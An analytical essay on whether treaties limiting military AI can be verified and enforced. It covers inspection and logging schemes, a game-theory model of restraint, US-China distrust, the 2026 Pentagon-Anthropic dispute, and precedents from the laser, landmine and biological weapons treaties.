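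Suppose a treaty lets two navies keep 100 loitering munitions each, provided that an operator approves every strike. Inspectors can count the munitions, but whether a strike needs approval depends on the software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the same hardware can attack under remote control or by itself. A state has to build another missile to exceed a limit on missiles, but engineers could break the approval rule by loading a new program into all 100 munitions soon after the inspectors left.

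A software update can also make a navy's weapons non-compliant by accident. Engineers might retrain the software to cope with jamming and not notice that it now continues an attack when the radio link fails. Passing an inspection is therefore weak evidence that the munitions will still comply after a later update.

Inspectors who read the code would also learn how to defeat the weapon, for instance which decoys fool it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this trade-off between transparency and security as part of every agreement with monitoring. Its severity depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish and have few other uses, so states could agree to limit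 them. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, but specialised enough that inspections reveal little about anything else.

Drones and cyber weapons are both widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where states have reached almost no agreements. Their comparison is discouraging for AI, which is at least as widespread as drones, though they don't claim that technology alone decides whether states reach agreements.

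Specialists disagree about how far preparation could help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that preparation could make verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that limits on AI in nuclear systems would be daunting to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. Both may be right, because a large data centre that consumes a lot of power is easier to detect than a software file that ranks warnings in a command bunker. Much of the military AI discussed in the talks is more like the warning software.

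Technical evidence also cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable doubt. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections, but it still bound its members not to conduct the tests that could be detected without them. A treaty on AI could be partial in the same way.

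In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after a debate in which verification was a major issue. Scientific reports in 2002 and 2012 examined the technical questions, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used alleged verification problems as a pretext for opposing arms control. A delegation that says a rule on AI could not be verified may be giving a technical opinion or simply refusing to accept the rule.

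### What inspections, logs and limits could show

The least intrusive proposal is to inspect procedures instead of code. An army would show its testing rules, its operators' training records and the name of the officer who approved each system. Inspectors of chemical plants already review similar records. Military inspectors could discover that an army had never trained its operators on the software they use. But they could not judge the quality of the tests without seeing the results, or know whether officers would follow the procedures in a war.

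CSET's *AI Verification* describes a narrower technical inspection. The parties would designate the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, such as the firing circuit, as "verification zones", and inspectors would examine only those. This could show that a particular munition cannot fire without a signal from its operator, but inspectors would learn nothing about munitions in a depot they did not know of.

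*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) suggests dealing with updates by building the permitted behaviour into hardware that engineers cannot reprogram, or by attaching devices that alert inspectors to any change. But if a navy repaired its software on the eve of a conflict, its rival might take the alert as evidence of cheating.

Another approach is to check attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, dealt with compliance before the Geneva talks began, and Altmann's later article explains how secure logs would work:

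1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each record. Changing any part of the record would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The console sends its code to the weapon immediately, which provides evidence that the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
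4. An international body collects the codes. Months later, it asks for the original records of some attacks and checks that they match.

The army keeps its video secret while the information is still useful to an enemy. If it carries out 1,000 drone strikes, 20 of them without an operator, and the international body checks 50 at random, the body has just under a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the 20. The body could also look more closely at suspicious attacks, such as those in which a drone reacted faster than a person could.

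Logs cannot prove in advance that a weapon is unable to attack by itself. They also depend on a complete list of attacks, so inspectors would need witnesses or wreckage to discover a strike that the army left out. A valid log may show that an officer pressed the button after three seconds, but not whether the officer understood the target.

States could instead restrict things that outsiders can observe. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, whatever software they use, so that a photograph of one would be evidence of a violation. But armies would also lose their remotely controlled drones, and Altmann writes that too many countries already own armed drones to give them up soon. Rules on behaviour would require states to give up less. A navy can see whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance, but not whether it will still do so after a software update,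 and it cannot observe AI inside a nuclear command centre at all.

The remaining physical target is computing power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that visits to data centres could often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors might confirm that a country is not training a very large model without declaring it. But running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and a drone's image-recognition program may never have needed a large data centre, even for training.

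A fixed limit on computing power also becomes outdated. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a program that needs the full limit today would need only a sixteenth of it in three years.

Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the treaty then cite this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against another government.

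### When restraint pays

The US–Russian New START treaty on nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, although both countries knew how to verify it. Besides good verification, an agreement therefore needs governments that each prefer keeping it to breaking it.

At the summit in A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma. A small example shows what could resolve such a dilemma. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to deploy a new autonomous weapon. The numbers are illustrative, and each state prefers a higher number.

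| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 for each | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| **A deploys** | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. A is better off deploying in both cases, and so is B, so they both deploy and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Signing a treaty without checks doesn't change these payoffs.

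Now suppose that A cheats on a treaty and B finds out in time with probability *p*. "In time" means before A has gained anything from its lead. B then deploys too, and both get 2. On average, cheating pays A:

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Keeping the treaty has a payoff of 3, so restraint holds only if 3 is at least 4 − 2*p*, which means *p* must be at least one half. Inspectors can therefore miss up to half of violations and still deter cheating, but they have to be quick. The audit of drone strikes described above had a better than even chance of finding a violation, but because it took place months after the attacks, it would hardly deter an army that expected to win the war by then.

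The required probability depends on what the two states want:

| Change to the example | Restraint holds if *p* is at least |
|---|---|
| No change | 1/2 |
| Mutual restraint pays 3.5 instead of 3 | 1/4 |
| Deploying alone pays 3.2 instead of 4 | 1/6 |
| Deploying alone pays 6 instead of 4 | 3/4 |
| A false alarm ends the treaty one time in five when both comply | 3/5 |
| One state expects 3 from mutual deployment instead of 2 | 1 for that state |

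Fairly weak inspections would be enough to deter cheating if states valued restraint more, as they might after a frightening accident. They would also be enough if the rival could copy the weapon within months, because the short-lived lead would reduce the payoff from deploying alone to 3.2. If that payoff were below 3, neither state would want to cheat on a partner that complied.

Even then, each state would have to trust the other, because the payoff for holding back alone is still only 1. If the payoff for deploying alone were 2.5, for example, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

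The last row of the table describes a state that expects to win an open competition. It gets 3 with or without a treaty, so it has no reason to sign one. Daley similarly argues that two governments may accept monitoring of advanced AI if neither expects a small lead to last, but that a leader that expects a lasting advantage will not.

The United States and China both seem to think a military advantage in AI is worth having. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that neither country is willing to look weak, and that both want to use the technology to change the situation in their own favour. Yuan writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts see AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve". US policy aims to keep the country's lead. These attitudes make binding commitments on AI in conventional weapons less likely.

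Evidence from past wars also suggests that a rival's response matters more than a treaty's legal force. In a study cited by Lamberth and Scharre, James Morrow examined 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that reciprocity was the key to whether states obeyed the laws of war, and that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status seems to have little effect on whether arms control succeeds, though a formal text helps states agree on what they expect of each other. If they are right, making the existing declarations on military AI binding would achieve little unless states could also detect violations and respond to them.

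Reciprocity is also risky because an accident can trigger retaliation. Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could end a treaty in the same way, particularly if its owner could not explain the failure.

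### Two accounts of the technology dispute

Chinese experts see US technology policy as the main reason for distrust. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, cites tighter export controls, investment screening, the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology) and a US government plan that refers to winning the AI race. Xiao writes that China sees these measures as meant to contain it, preserve US hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to progress. This view helps explain Jake Sullivan's observation that Chinese officials tend to see US proposals to limit a technology as a trap.

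US officials explain the controls as a response to "military–civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its companies, universities and armed forces. If a chip sold to a Chinese company might be used to train a military model, the sale is a military risk. Some US companies act on the same concern. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 26 February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using its models (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Pentagon had designated some of these firms as Chinese military companies.

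Washington also complains about Chinese secrecy. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, which specifies who must review them, while China's armed forces have no comparable public rule. Qi's account, though generally sympathetic to China's position, unintentionally supports this complaint, because it cites the directive and a diplomatic declaration for the United States but only position papers and diplomatic initiatives for China.

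Both governments raise valid objections, but each also does some of what it objects to. The Pentagon buys AI from commercial laboratories too, and China wants access to foreign chips while disclosing little about its army's AI. Distrust alone does not rule out a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as deeply and still signed arms control treaties. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, Washington and Moscow learned from more than 30 years of inspections how to protect their secrets during visits, which let them accept more intrusive checks under New START. The United States and China have no such experience with military AI.

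The dispute over chips makes it harder to agree on limits for the part of AI that inspectors could check most easily. Lamberth and Scharre use the US chip controls of October 2022 as an example of how states could restrict computing power. A Chinese negotiator would probably see a treaty limit on chips as a continuation of those controls, unless it restricted US data centres just as strictly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

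Private companies lead the development of AI, unlike that of nuclear weapons, which governments led. A government that signs a treaty on military AI therefore has to make companies comply with it. The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the extent and limits of a government's control over them.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other leading model in autonomous weapons. The dispute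 over weapons, at least, seems to have been about what the Pentagon might do in future.

Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and offered to help improve them. A person familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, argued that the government, not individual firms, should have the final say. Elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights, but a supplier can reasonably decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

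On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Courts reached different conclusions about the designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

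On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

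By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems, including the Maven intelligence analysis platform. The Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic could withhold its own product and cause some delay, but it could not stop the government from buying a similar one elsewhere.

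A company's conditions are a poor substitute for a treaty. OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon ruled out directing autonomous weapons. It also said that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. China could not base its defence plans on a US company's willingness to give up a customer, and it would not necessarily learn of a violation.

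A treaty would need national laws requiring companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Companies would object that inspectors might see trade secrets, but governments overcame such objections to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private factories. Models already in circulation are harder to control. In the early 2020s, free equivalents of two leading OpenAI models appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online. An army can adapt a copy without telling the company that made the model, and no law can recall every copy. Companies are still probably the least serious of the four obstacles, because a government that wanted a treaty could regulate most of them.

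### Lasers, landmines and biological weapons

Binding rules on military AI may still be possible, though some diplomats and analysts conclude from these difficulties that they are not. States have already agreed to three binding treaties that do not provide for routine international inspections.

| | Blinding lasers (1995) | Landmines (1997) | Biological weapons (1972) | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
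| Did armies have the weapon already? | Hardly | Yes, in large numbers | Some did | Yes, for many uses |
| Value to the major powers | Low | Moderate | Low compared with nuclear weapons | High |
| Can outsiders recognise what is banned? | Sometimes, from its design | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Did the US, Russia and China join? | All three | None | All three | No treaty |

The three powers stayed out of the treaty that bans the most easily recognised weapon and joined the two treaties covering weapons they valued less. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but they support the view that incentives matter more than verification.

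The laser protocol bans weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so armies could keep range-finders and other useful lasers. States could likewise ban a single use of AI, which is also a general technology. The best candidate is a machine that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons, which hardly any government says it wants. The United States and China could turn the Lima sentence into a treaty without inspections, because neither would gain much by cheating. With most autonomous weapons, a state would gain more by cheating. Altmann argued in 2024 that states could still ban these weapons before armies came to depend on them, but expected that chance to disappear within a few years.

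Campaigners rely more on the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons should follow earlier legal models. Like mines, some autonomous weapons can kill a person whom no soldier has chosen as a target. The mine ban is also simple, and Lamberth and Scharre find that armies have obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be nearly as simple, but a ban on all military AI could not, because nobody could define its limits. Members of the mine treaty must also report how they destroy their stocks. Such reports would give less assurance about software, because an army that deletes a program may have kept a copy.

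Biological weapons resemble AI most closely. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on verification: many governments and companies are involved, research capabilities have spread worldwide, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. All three also apply to AI. According to Daley, disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls also helped defeat a verification protocol, and the same disputes would probably arise over AI.

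The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can accept a binding ban they cannot verify, but the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years. The United States could take that risk because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and could deter an attack with nuclear ones. An army that gave up autonomous drones would have no such substitute on the battlefield if its enemy cheated and jammed its radio links.
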